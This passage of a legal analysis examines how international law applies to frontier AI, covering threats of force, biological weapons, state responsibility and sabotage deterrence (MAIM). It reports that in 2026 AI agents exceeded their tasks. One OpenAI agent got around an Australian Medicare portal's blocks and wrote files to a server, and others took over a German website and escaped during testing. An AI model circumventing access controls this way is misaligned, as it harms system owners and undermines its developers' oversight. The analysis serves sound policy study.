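Druzin and colleagues answer that the right to life is also customary law, because states universally recognize it, and so it binds a state that is not a party to any treaty containing it. This is convincing for the ban on arbitrary killing. No government claims a right to murder people, and governments that do it usually deny it or offer a legal excuse. The argument is less convincing for a duty to regulate private companies. Recognition of the right in general doesn't show that states regulate companies because they think international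 law requires it, least of all for a disputed danger from a new technology.

A claimant has a better argument against China under the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which China ratified in 1992. Article 6 requires states to ensure the survival and development of children "to the maximum extent possible". China made a reservation, but it concerns family planning and has no bearing on AI. The United States is the only UN member that has not ratified the convention, but it is bound by the broader duty under the covenant.

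The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child is also more willing than the European Court to protect people abroad. In 2021, in a climate case brought by Greta Thunberg and other young people, it accepted that a state can owe duties to children in other countries if it controls the source of the emissions, but it refused to hear the case because the children had not gone to their national courts. China has not accepted the committee's complaints procedure, so a child could not use it against China.

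### What is left without precaution?

Even if the argument from precaution failed, states that are parties to the covenant would still have to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats. The UN Human Rights Committee applies this duty to threats in general but mentions precaution only for the environment. A threat can be reasonably foreseeable without being probable, so a government could not wait to act until deaths were more likely than not.

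If tests showed that a new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, the state would know of the threat without relying on the precautionary principle. It would have to take reasonable measures, such as forbidding release until the developer added working safeguards. The same would be true if a system had repeatedly broken out of its test environment and attacked hospital computers. If people died, the state would also have to investigate.

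The claim about extinction would be much weaker, because the claimant would have to show that loss of human control was reasonably foreseeable, using evidence about actual systems as well as expert opinion. A government might then have to monitor developers and test their models for dangerous abilities, because it could not otherwise judge which threats were foreseeable. But if those tests found nothing alarming, the right to life would not oblige it to stop a company from training a more capable model.

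## Do the rules on force and weapons reach a civilian AI project?

The duties to prevent cross-border harm and to protect life mostly concern dangers that a home state fails to control. Rival governments also fear that the owner of a system that works as intended might use it against them. A claim based on that fear would rely on different rules, which forbid states to threaten force, intervene in each other's affairs or develop certain weapons.

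### What counts as a threat of force?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against other states. In its 1996 nuclear weapons opinion, the International Court of Justice noted that this ban applies whatever weapon a state uses, and that the Charter neither prohibits nor permits any particular weapon. So a state can violate Article 2(4) with an AI system as well as with a missile, but having either one does not in itself violate it.

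Under the ICJ's test, a state that declares it is ready to use force makes an unlawful threat if the force itself would be unlawful. The Court's examples were threats of force to obtain territory or to make another state follow a particular political or economic path. A state may lawfully promise to fight back against an invasion, as long as its defense would be necessary and proportionate.

Some governments argued that merely possessing nuclear weapons was an unlawful threat. The Court accepted that possession may justify an inference that a state is prepared to use them, and that deterrence only works if the intention to use them is credible. But it held that the legality of deterrence depends on the particular use of force that the state envisages. It would be hard to show that a model in training is an unlawful threat under this test because, while the effects of firing a nuclear missile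 are easy to describe, the owner of a general-purpose model may have no use of force in mind.

*Nuclear Threats Under International Law Part I* (Hood and Cormier, 2024) describes a threat as an explicit or implicit promise to use force, which must be credible and reach its target. To be credible, the state only has to be capable of carrying out the threat and show some commitment to doing so. Lawyers disagree about whether a threat needs a demand (Hood and Cormier think it doesn't) and whether it must name a target.

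A claimant's best argument is that the project is an implicit threat of force, because Hood and Cormier accept that a sudden build-up of weapons can be one, depending on the circumstances. A government that spent its military budget on superintelligence during a border crisis might come close to making such a threat. But in the contras case, the ICJ was not satisfied that American military maneuvers near Nicaragua amounted to a threat of force. A tribunal did find a threat of force in a 2000 incident, when the crews of Surinamese patrol boats told those on an oil rig in disputed waters to leave within 12 hours or face the consequences.

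### Talk of dominance

The White House's July 2025 AI strategy called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". China has said it intends to lead the world in AI by 2030. The American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen conclude in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to be a use of force or an imminent armed attack against the United States. Their conclusion is probably not wishful thinking, because they were looking for lawful ways to sabotage Chinese training data and the opposite conclusion would have given them a justification.

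Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could quickly invent weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence, and that no rival could rely on its promise to use the system peacefully. They conclude that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war".

This is a plausible account of how a frightened government might react, but a rival's fear doesn't meet the ICJ's test, which requires a readiness to use unlawful force. Hendrycks and Khoja also concede that building superintelligence "is not yet widely viewed as a grave escalation". They expect norms to change, but their prediction isn't evidence that states already hold that view.

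A head of government would have to go well beyond talk of leadership, as these invented statements to a rival show.

| Statement | Likely assessment |
|---|---|
| "We will lead the world in AI." | Not a threat of force |
| "Once our system is finished, nobody will be able to challenge us." | Menacing, but it promises no particular use of force |
| "If you invade us, our system will disable your missiles." | A threat, but lawful if the response would be necessary and proportionate |
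| "Leave the islands, or our system will crash your military aircraft." | An unlawful threat, if it is credible |

If the system in the last statement did not exist yet, the threat's credibility would depend on how close the system was to completion and on what the government's earlier systems could do. The threatened attack would also have to count as force. Destroying aircraft plainly would, but the law is less clear for cyber operations that only disrupt. As Corn and Jensen point out, many people argue that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, was a use of force, but no state has claimed that it was.

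A state could also convey the threat through an act. If a government briefly blacked out a neighbor's capital during a territorial dispute, the neighbor would almost certainly understand the threat without a written explanation. A company executive's boast about beating China would not count as a threat by the state, because executives do not speak for the state.

Even an unlawful threat would not make the AI project unlawful. The wrongful act would be the threat itself, so the state could end the violation by credibly withdrawing the threat, and it could keep training the model.

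### Why gaining power is not yet coercion

International law also forbids a state to intervene in another's affairs. According to Corn and Jensen, an intervention is prohibited if it is coercive and aimed at matters the other state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy.

The contras case shows how demanding the first element is. The ICJ held that the United States had intervened in Nicaragua by arming and training the rebels. The United States had also stopped economic aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 percent and later imposed a trade embargo, but the Court did not regard these measures as a breach of the customary ban on intervention. So even deliberate and painful economic pressure is not necessarily coercion in the legal sense.

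Corn and Jensen judge coercion by the outcome a state intends, so an operation may be coercive if the state means to dictate another's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative. Merely becoming more powerful does not meet this test. Suppose a country discovers the world's only large deposit of a mineral that every battery needs. Its neighbors will be more careful about offending it, but it hasn't coerced them, because it hasn't tried to make them do anything. Corn and Jensen similarly conclude that AI research is not a prohibited intervention "in most cases". An exception might be a government that offered to pause a military AI project only if a neighboring state changed its constitution.

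Hendrycks and Khoja call the pursuit of total dominance "unilateral and coercive", turning around a phrase that critics at RAND, an American research organization, had used about threats to sabotage AI projects. In the legal sense the phrase fits the sabotage threats better, since they are meant to make a government give up something it has chosen to do. (Whether sabotage could ever be justified is a separate question.)

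Hendrycks and Khoja argue more persuasively that if the first superintelligence gave its owner control over every other government at once, the ban on intervention would apply only when nobody was left who could enforce it. That is a good reason to want a new rule, but it doesn't make acquiring power a form of coercion under the existing one.

### Biological weapons and general-purpose models

A claimant might do better with a treaty that bans development itself, such as the Biological Weapons Convention. Article I covers agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, as well as weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes".

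A trained model is a very large set of numbers, so it is neither a biological agent nor a toxin. It might count as equipment if someone built it to steer a drone that sprays anthrax, but a chatbot that can explain how to grow a virus is not designed to use one.

The Biological Weapons Convention defines the weapons it bans broadly, and intentionally so, according to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats (NTI, 2025). An earlier ban covered only the use of such weapons, which let many countries keep offensive programs. Article I covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", which would include a pathogen designed by an AI system.

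*The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same words to argue that the Convention covers synthetic DNA. It also cites a declaration by the parties that Article I applies to developments in the life sciences and "in other fields of science relevant to the Convention". A claimant could reasonably say that AI is now one of these fields. But unlike synthetic DNA, a language model can't become part of a weapon, so the paper's argument covers a pathogen designed by a model but not the model itself.

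The test in Article I is also purpose, not ability. The Convention doesn't ban fermenters, though the same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. A general-purpose model that helps vaccine researchers has a peaceful purpose even if the same knowledge would help a terrorist. If a defense ministry trained a model only to make viruses deadlier and began using it to plan a weapon, the state would be developing prohibited agents. The training data and internal tests would be good evidence of the state's purpose.

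How much current models would help someone develop a chemical or biological weapon is disputed. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* said that AI systems "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons", for example by explaining how to obtain pathogens or by troubleshooting laboratory work. It called the evidence "limited and contested", partly because laboratory evaluations may miss the complexity of building a real weapon. In its June 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Such findings affect what a government has to do about a model, even though they do not make the model a weapon.

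### What must a government prevent?

The duty to stop private work on biological weapons comes from Article IV of the Convention, which requires each party to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" their development on its territory or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. The United Nations disarmament office's *Guide to Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention* notes that the parties have never agreed on a checklist of necessary measures. Each party decides based on its own assessment of the biological risks it faces.

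A claimant would stress the word "prevent". If an amateur can't make a virus mainly because they lack the expertise, and a model supplies that expertise, a criminal law that punishes the amateur afterwards may not be enough. Safeguards on the model might then be a necessary measure. Alexanian and colleagues argue similarly that governments should have DNA suppliers screen both the sequences and the customers who order them.

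The home state has several answers. Article IV covers weapons that people develop under a state's own jurisdiction, so if someone in another country misused an American model, preventing the weapon would primarily be that country's duty. Article X also requires parties to avoid hampering peaceful research and technological development, which is a strong argument against banning the training of models that are mostly useful for purposes other than weapons. State practice also supports the home state. Alexanian and colleagues found export controls on genetic material in every state they knew to have DNA synthesis companies, but few states had expressly extended their domestic controls to synthetic DNA. They want governments to close that gap. Until governments do, it is hard to argue that the parties already read Article IV as requiring controls on software, which is further removed from a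 weapon than DNA is.

Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, goes further in some respects. It binds every UN member, including the few outside the Convention. States must have effective laws that prohibit non-state actors from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also establish controls to prevent the proliferation of these weapons, including export controls and "appropriate controls over related materials".

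The resolution defines related materials to include technology that could be used to design such weapons, provided the technology is covered by a relevant treaty or arrangement or is on a national control list. Some AI models seem to fit the first part of that definition, but they must also meet the second. Governments already list some software for DNA synthesizers. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models (the numbers a model learns in training) to the American list, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Because the duty depends partly on what governments choose to list, it is a weak basis for arguing that a government should have listed more.

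As with the right to life, the claim is strongest if a government knows that an amateur could use a model to make a deadly virus and still lets the developer release the model without workable safeguards. But no international court has decided such a case under the Convention.

Proving a breach would also be difficult because the Convention has no system for verifying compliance, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that the United States has accused Russia and North Korea of violating the Convention, and that Russia has accused the United States. A party can ask the Security Council to investigate, but the United States and China could each veto an investigation of itself. When Russia asked for an investigation in 2022 over American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, only Russia and China voted for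 it.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires each party, when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, to determine whether using it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. China and the United Kingdom are parties. The United States is not, but it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

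Article 36 applies to what a state obtains for its own forces. A company that trains a model to write software and answer questions is not giving its home state a means of warfare, so there is nothing to review. If the army bought the same model to select targets, it would have to review the targeting system, including the model's part in it, but not every other use of the model.

A review wouldn't settle the main worry about superintelligence anyway. The lawyers have to check whether the weapon would be lawful in its normal, expected use, for instance whether it can distinguish soldiers from civilians, but not whether the system might escape during training. The state also doesn't have to show the result to anyone else.

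### What is unlawful now

These rules already make some conduct involving AI unlawful for states that are party to the relevant treaty. The last column shows what the state would have to end or put right.

| Conduct | Rule | What must change |
|---|---|---|
| A ministry trains a model to design a pathogen as a weapon | Biological Weapons Convention, Article I | The whole program, including the training |
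| A government gives that model to another country's biological weapons program | Article III, which forbids such assistance | The assistance |
| A government has no law against private people making biological weapons, with or without AI | Article IV and Resolution 1540 | The missing law |
| A government lets a company release a model that it knows would enable amateurs at home to make a deadly virus, though workable safeguards exist | Probably Article IV | The release without safeguards |
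| An army adopts an AI targeting system without checking whether its use would be lawful | Article 36 of the 1977 protocol | The missing review |
| A government threatens to use its AI system to seize territory | UN Charter, Article 2(4) | The threat |

Only the weapons program in the first row would have to stop training its model. If a private company ran that program, its home state would have to shut it down under Article IV. A company that trains a more powerful general-purpose model for ordinary customers does none of these things, even if the model turns out to be able to provide a lot of information about viruses.

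## Was any state in breach when AI agents entered foreign systems in 2026?

A model not intended as a weapon may still get into another country's computers while its developer is training or testing it. This happened at least twice in 2026, in Australia and in Germany. The Australian case is better documented. The intrusion did little damage, so a claim based on it would be weak, but the case shows how the law applies to real facts.

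### From skin medicines to a government server

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI researchers asked an experimental model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). OpenAI used the model for internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public products. The model was working as an agent, meaning it searched the internet and chose its own next steps.

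The search led to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The portal repeatedly blocked the agent's requests. In *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent got around the blocks, opened public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, a company spokesperson said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

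OpenAI discovered the breach on about 11 August, while it was reviewing its models' past activity. It was doing so because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September by emailing a generic address that staff check once a day, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). Albanese made the breach public in New York on 23 September.

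He said the agents might also have interacted with three other government sites. His deputy, Richard Marles, said those interactions appeared "entirely normal", which now looks too optimistic. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to Australian lawmakers because the company's models had accessed more than one government website "in ways they were not directed to", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*.

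In the spring, a group of OpenAI agents took over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other AI agents, according to a Reuters report of 4 September quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation* (2026). The July attack is less useful for testing international law because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations, but did not name them, so outsiders can't tell whether any were abroad.

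### Whom did Australia blame?

Albanese blamed OpenAI, telling its chief executive, Sam Altman, that Australia was extremely concerned and that the company had taken far too long to report the breach. He also asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offense and whether to refer the matter to the police. Marles said a taskforce would examine whether the breach had violated *Australian* law, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

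Albanese met President Trump the night before announcing the breach. MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI agent 'infiltrated' Australian government website, PM says* reports that he declined to say whether he had raised the breach with Trump. No known public statement by Australia, Germany or any other government accuses the United States of breaking international law over these intrusions.

The taskforce's review led to 18 recommendations, which the government published and accepted on 10 November. They include considering whether to make companies report misaligned behavior and AI cyber incidents within a fixed time, and whether to create new criminal laws, including an offense of "failure to prevent". According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a company would commit this offense if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not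 taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Albanese also announced a regulator that could fine companies. The recommendations themselves create no new duties, and the government has not released the full review. None of the reported recommendations concerns a claim against the United States.

Australia's silence is some evidence that it saw no violation, since a government might be expected to say so if it thought an ally had violated its rights. But there are other good explanations. Marles called the impact "relatively minor", and the information the agent took has since become public. Australia may have complained privately. It also wants AI companies to train their models in Australia, and OpenAI is helping to build a large data center outside Sydney. If Australia claimed that a home state is responsible for its developers' agents, other countries could later make the same claim against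 Australia.

The silence also proves little about customary law. The International Law Commission treats a state's failure to react as evidence that it accepts a practice as law only if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A small leak of health statistics may not have called for a legal protest. Australia has not lost the right to make one either. In 1989 Nauru sued Australia over phosphate mining from before Nauru's independence in 1968, and the ICJ held in 1992 that the claim was not too late.

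### Was the agent's act American?

On the known facts, the agent's act is not attributable to the United States. An AI agent has no legal personality, so it makes sense to treat its acts as those of whoever runs it, as with any other tool. OpenAI's researchers ran this agent for the company's own purposes, and nothing public suggests that an American official instructed or controlled the search. Information Age reported in September that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, saw no sign that anyone was maliciously targeting Australia.

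The answer would change if an American health agency had run the same agent to compare drug prices. The agency is a state organ, so its use of the agent would be an act of the United States, even if nobody had authorized the agent to get around the blocks. A state is responsible for official conduct even when that conduct exceeds instructions. No international court has yet applied this rule to software that went beyond its task, but if governments could disown what their software did, they would have a good reason to give it their riskiest work.

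### Does unauthorized access violate sovereignty?

Even if an American agency had run the agent, Australia would still need to show that the United States had broken a rule. The obvious one is respect for sovereignty. States generally agree that a country has sovereignty over the computers on its territory. They disagree about whether sovereignty is itself a rule that a foreign state breaks by entering those computers, or only the principle behind narrower rules, such as the ban on coercive intervention.

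The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* of 2017 is a non-binding guide to the law of cyber operations that experts wrote under the auspices of a NATO-accredited center in Estonia. Under its Rule 4, a state must not conduct cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. A state can violate another's sovereignty by infringing its territorial integrity, or by interfering with or usurping its inherently governmental functions, such as collecting taxes or running elections.

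*The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki 2026) sorts governments by how much protection they think sovereignty gives. The last column of this table applies each position to a version of the June breach in which an American agency ran the agent.

| Position | Who takes it | Would the access be a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorized access by a state violates sovereignty | France and the African Union | Yes |
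| There must be physical damage, a loss of functionality, or interference with inherently governmental functions | The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, Japan and most Western states | Probably not |
| Sovereignty has not yet become a separate rule | The United Kingdom | Only if the access was coercive, which it was not |
| A cyber operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances" | The United States | Unclear |

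The answer in the second row is "probably" because investigators were still examining the files that the agent wrote to the server. Reading statistics about Medicare does not interfere with administering it, which may well be an inherently governmental function. If the agent had stopped Medicare from paying doctors, the access would have been a violation on that view too.

Germany might have had the stronger case on the facts, because taking over a website is closer to a loss of functionality. But Germany said in its 2021 position on cyber operations that negligible functional impairments do not in themselves violate sovereignty.

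In the actual cases, none of these positions would give Australia or Germany a claim that the United States itself violated their sovereignty. Even the African Union's text covers only access "by a State", not access by a private company's agent.

Kurosaki thinks that customary law is moving toward the strict position of France and the African Union because governments now want to protect their AI models from theft. A spy who copies a model does no physical damage and leaves it working normally, so the law protects the model only if unauthorized access is itself a violation. He may be right, but he concedes that a majority of states is not enough to create custom, and the United States and the United Kingdom are surely among the states that a rule on cyber operations would specially affect.

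If the United States adopted the strict rule to protect its AI companies from foreign spies, any unauthorized access by an American agency's AI agent to systems in another state would violate that state's sovereignty, even if it did no harm.

### Can a state violate sovereignty by accident?

In the EJIL: Talk! article, Tsvetelina van Benthem asks whether the rule on sovereignty requires intent. She assumes that the rule exists and looks for its elements in governments' published positions on cyberspace. In her example, a state uses an AI model to defend itself against outside threats, and the model, without its deployers' knowledge, mounts an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty.

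The general law of state responsibility does not require intent, so any such requirement would have to come from the rule on sovereignty. Neither form of violation in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* obviously requires intent. For example, a server that stops working has lost its functionality even if no one meant to disable it.

An earlier dispute over a satellite also involved unintended entry into another state's territory. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada relied on a treaty about damage from space objects, but also claimed that the satellite's trespass was enough by itself to violate its sovereignty. The Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars in 1981, about half of what Canada had asked for, without admitting liability. No tribunal ruled on the claim, so it shows only what Canada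 thought the law was.

A state whose AI agent entered a foreign system could reply that Rule 4 covers only operations that states *conduct*, and that it never decided to conduct this one. This argument has some merit when the entry was an accident that nobody could have predicted. But if it always succeeded, states would benefit from deploying systems they understood poorly.

Under Article 23 of the Articles on State Responsibility, an act is not wrongful if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control made it materially impossible for the state to comply. The International Law Commission gives the example of bad weather that drives a state's aircraft into foreign territory. A state cannot use this defense if it assumed the risk. A government that connected an agent to the internet, knowing that such agents sometimes get around blocks, would probably have assumed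 that risk.

However, the agent's entry did not breach the ban on intervention, on which the United Kingdom relies. That ban requires coercion, and an agent looking for figures on skin medicines was not trying to coerce Australia.

### What did Washington know in June?

Since the agent's act was not attributable to the United States, Australia's better argument is that the United States breached a duty to stop others from using its territory to violate Australia's rights. Australia would have to prove that this duty applies in cyberspace and that the United States had the necessary knowledge. It would also have to show that the agent ran on computers in the United States, which the public accounts don't establish. If the computers were in a third country, that country would have the primary duty.

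The duty's status is uncertain. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" committed with information technology. As UNIDIR explains, the experts presented this as a voluntary norm, though some states consider it binding. The Netherlands said in 2019 that due diligence is an obligation in its own right. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice and *opinio juris* to support a general obligation.

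Australia's own position would not help it much. In a legal annex to its 2017 cyber strategy, Australia said that a state should take reasonable steps to end an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory if it is aware of the act and able to end it. Australia would therefore have to show that the United States was aware of the agent's intrusion while it was happening.

The phrase "internationally wrongful acts" causes another problem, because a private company's intrusion is not one. The experts' 2021 report says states should not permit *non-state actors* to commit such acts from their territory, so the experts probably meant acts that would be wrongful if a state did them. The wording of *Corfu Channel*, "acts contrary to the rights of other states", avoids this problem. But the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* also requires serious adverse consequences for the other state, and the United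 States could quote Marles to argue that they were minor.

Even if all of this went in Australia's favor, the claim would probably fail because of the dates.

| Event | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over a German website | Spring 2026 | 4 September |
| An OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | 23 September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July | July |
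| Anthropic's models break into three organizations' systems | During earlier testing | 30 July |

On 18 June OpenAI didn't know what its agent was doing, and nothing suggests that the American government knew more. The test in the experts' 2021 report is whether a state is aware, or has been notified in good faith, that a wrongful act is being carried out from its territory. The report doesn't add a duty to monitor everything that happens on networks there. The intrusion was over by the time OpenAI discovered it, so the United States could no longer have stopped it.

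Australia might argue that the United States should at least have foreseen the danger. That would be hard to prove for June, because the German takeover had already happened but was not yet public. Even in July, the attack on Hugging Face began with an escape that OpenAI had not anticipated, according to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*.

### A second intrusion

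Suppose that in 2027 another American developer tests an agent with an open internet connection. The agent gets into an Australian hospital network and shuts down surgery scheduling for two days. The claim would then be much stronger, because the harm would be serious and the United States would have had ample warning.

The American government could hardly claim ignorance of the danger. OpenAI has notified dozens of outside parties about its models' activity, and Albanese announced the Medicare breach to the world's press. According to Thinkable Review's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused to let OpenAI blame "a bunch of agents" for the Hugging Face attack. This account is second-hand, but Australia could use such remarks to show that senior American officials knew what these agents could do.

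Ryan Calo, an American law professor, has pointed out that defendants in later lawsuits will find it harder to call such incidents unforeseeable now that they have begun to happen. He was talking about companies, but the same reasoning applies to governments.

Australia could also show that reasonable precautions existed. Kwon told the October hearing that OpenAI now watches its models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, suggested disconnecting the computer from the internet. The United States could require either measure without stopping the training.

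Kwon said new monitoring had allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales within 48 hours about another improper access, Infobae reports. Australia did not learn of the Medicare breach for 84 days. If the New South Wales access happened after the summer's disclosures, it would be better evidence that the United States should have foreseen the danger. But the reported harm is still very small, and faster reporting makes damage easier to limit.

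The United States would still have a good reply, which is that it knew only of a kind of danger, whereas Albania had known, or must have known, about actual mines in a particular channel. If the duty applies only once a state knows of a particular intrusion, the United States would have had to act only after somebody told it about the attack on the hospital. If the duty instead covers risks that a state ought to foresee, as under the Prevention Articles, the United States could be in breach for letting the developer run such tests without any rules on containment. Australia would then need to persuade a court that those duties cover harm through software.

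The disclosures of 2026 help Australia show foreseeability, but they don't establish which duty the United States owes. Australia could partly make up for this by formally notifying the United States of the earlier intrusions and asking what controls it has imposed. If another serious intrusion followed, the American government would find it difficult to explain any failure to act.

### Did OpenAI break the law?

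Whether OpenAI broke American or Australian law is a separate question. In the United States, unauthorized access to a computer system is an offense, and a company would be liable if an employee broke into one. Calo doubts that a criminal case over an AI agent would succeed, because the company would have to have been at least reckless. A civil claim is more likely to succeed. Some lawyers would hold developers strictly liable when an agent escapes, while others would hold them liable only if they had been negligent.

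Australian prosecutors have a similar difficulty. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, told Information Age that they would have to prove the intention or knowledge of the person or company that deployed the agent, which is very hard if nobody directed or foresaw what it did. Government sources initially thought a breach of Australian law was unlikely, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. McGuirk (2026) reported in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* that it was still unclear in November whether the agent's access had broken Australian law. The federal police had not opened an investigation, partly because nobody had formally reported a crime.

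The proposed "failure to prevent" offense would make such a case easier to prove, because the court would consider whether the company had taken reasonable steps. This test is close to the due diligence standard, but it would apply to the company and come from Australian law. An Australian court's verdict on OpenAI would not decide whether the United States had breached international law.

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime of 2001 requires its parties, including the United States and Australia, to make intentional unauthorized access to computers a crime. A party without such a law would be in breach. The United States has one, and the convention doesn't require it to punish access that nobody intended. The convention also requires parties to hold companies liable when poor supervision allows a person under their authority to commit an offense for the company's benefit. An AI agent isn't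 a person in that sense, so this provision doesn't cover what happened in June.

### Building the system or failing to contain it

The Medicare breach happened while OpenAI was still developing the model, but Australia's complaint would be about the access to its portal rather than the development itself. Australia would have had no such complaint if OpenAI had trained the same model on a network with no outside connection. If the United States breached any duty, it did so by letting a company give an agent internet access without adequate controls.

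The distinction affects what Australia could demand. It could ask the United States to require isolated test environments, live monitoring and prompt reports to foreign governments. It could not use the Medicare breach to demand an end to the training of more capable models, because the United States could prevent a repeat with much less drastic measures. That demand would be justified only if no available precaution could contain the system, and nothing suggests this was true of the agent that searched for skin medicine figures.

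## What may other states do if no wrong has been committed?

A government may fear a foreign AI project because it might succeed, and better containment would not remove that fear. Such a government may want to stop the project without waiting for a court to decide whether the home state has broken the law. If the home state has committed no wrong, other states may still respond with unfriendly acts that are lawful, but they lack the most useful legal ground for acts that would otherwise be unlawful.

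### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known plan for stopping a rival's AI project, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), doesn't depend on whether the rival has broken any law. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes MAIM as a form of deterrence. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

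Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state racing toward superintelligence endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the system. Losing control would put everyone at risk, and a state that keeps control may gain weapons that leave other states at its mercy. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage the project or threaten to, which gives a government less reason to start one. They think sabotage would be fairly easy, since nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, and an underground one could take three to five times as long to build.

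*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the actions a state could take against a rival's AI project on an escalation ladder. The mildest is spying on the developer. Next is covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or making the developer's chips fail more often, then open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, then physical attacks on them, and then wider hostilities. To keep a crisis from escalating, the paper recommends that governments explain this ladder to each other in advance, build data centers far from cities and allow inspections.

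Critics doubt that threats to sabotage AI projects would work. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. They add that fear of retaliation might deter the saboteur. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably delay a project rather than end it, and notes that even Stuxnet likely affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. MIRI also finds the plan circular, because a government would need inspections to know when to strike but could get inspections only by threatening to strike.

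In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates the probabilities of three claims, assuming the United States is the leader. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three claims hold. The estimates are one analyst's guesses, but they show how a plan can probably fail even if each step is plausible.

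Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still deter. Nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. They also say threats would be useful even if they only pushed a rival toward less risky methods. Two proposals from RAND would rely less on threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making AI infrastructure more resilient, whereas MAIM depends on that infrastructure being vulnerable. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favors mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war.

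Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities, and say they are describing incentives that states already have. They do not discuss whether sabotage would be lawful. Hendrycks and Khoja call threats of sabotage self-defense and say they can be "proportionate and justifiable", but they cite no rule of international law, and both "self-defense" and "proportionate" have narrower meanings in law than in ordinary speech. (A threat to bomb a data center is itself unlawful if the bombing would be.)

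### Unfriendly but lawful acts

A government needs no legal justification for retorsion, which is an unfriendly act that breaches none of its obligations. For example, it may recall its ambassador, refuse visas to a rival's engineers, end voluntary aid or forbid its own investors to fund a foreign laboratory.

Export controls are the most important example for AI. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. It did not have to show that Chinese AI research was wrongful, since no general rule obliges a country to sell technology to a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues also favor export controls, chiefly to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states. Under their proposal, a seller would need a license that identified the chips and the buyer, and the chips could report which country they were in.

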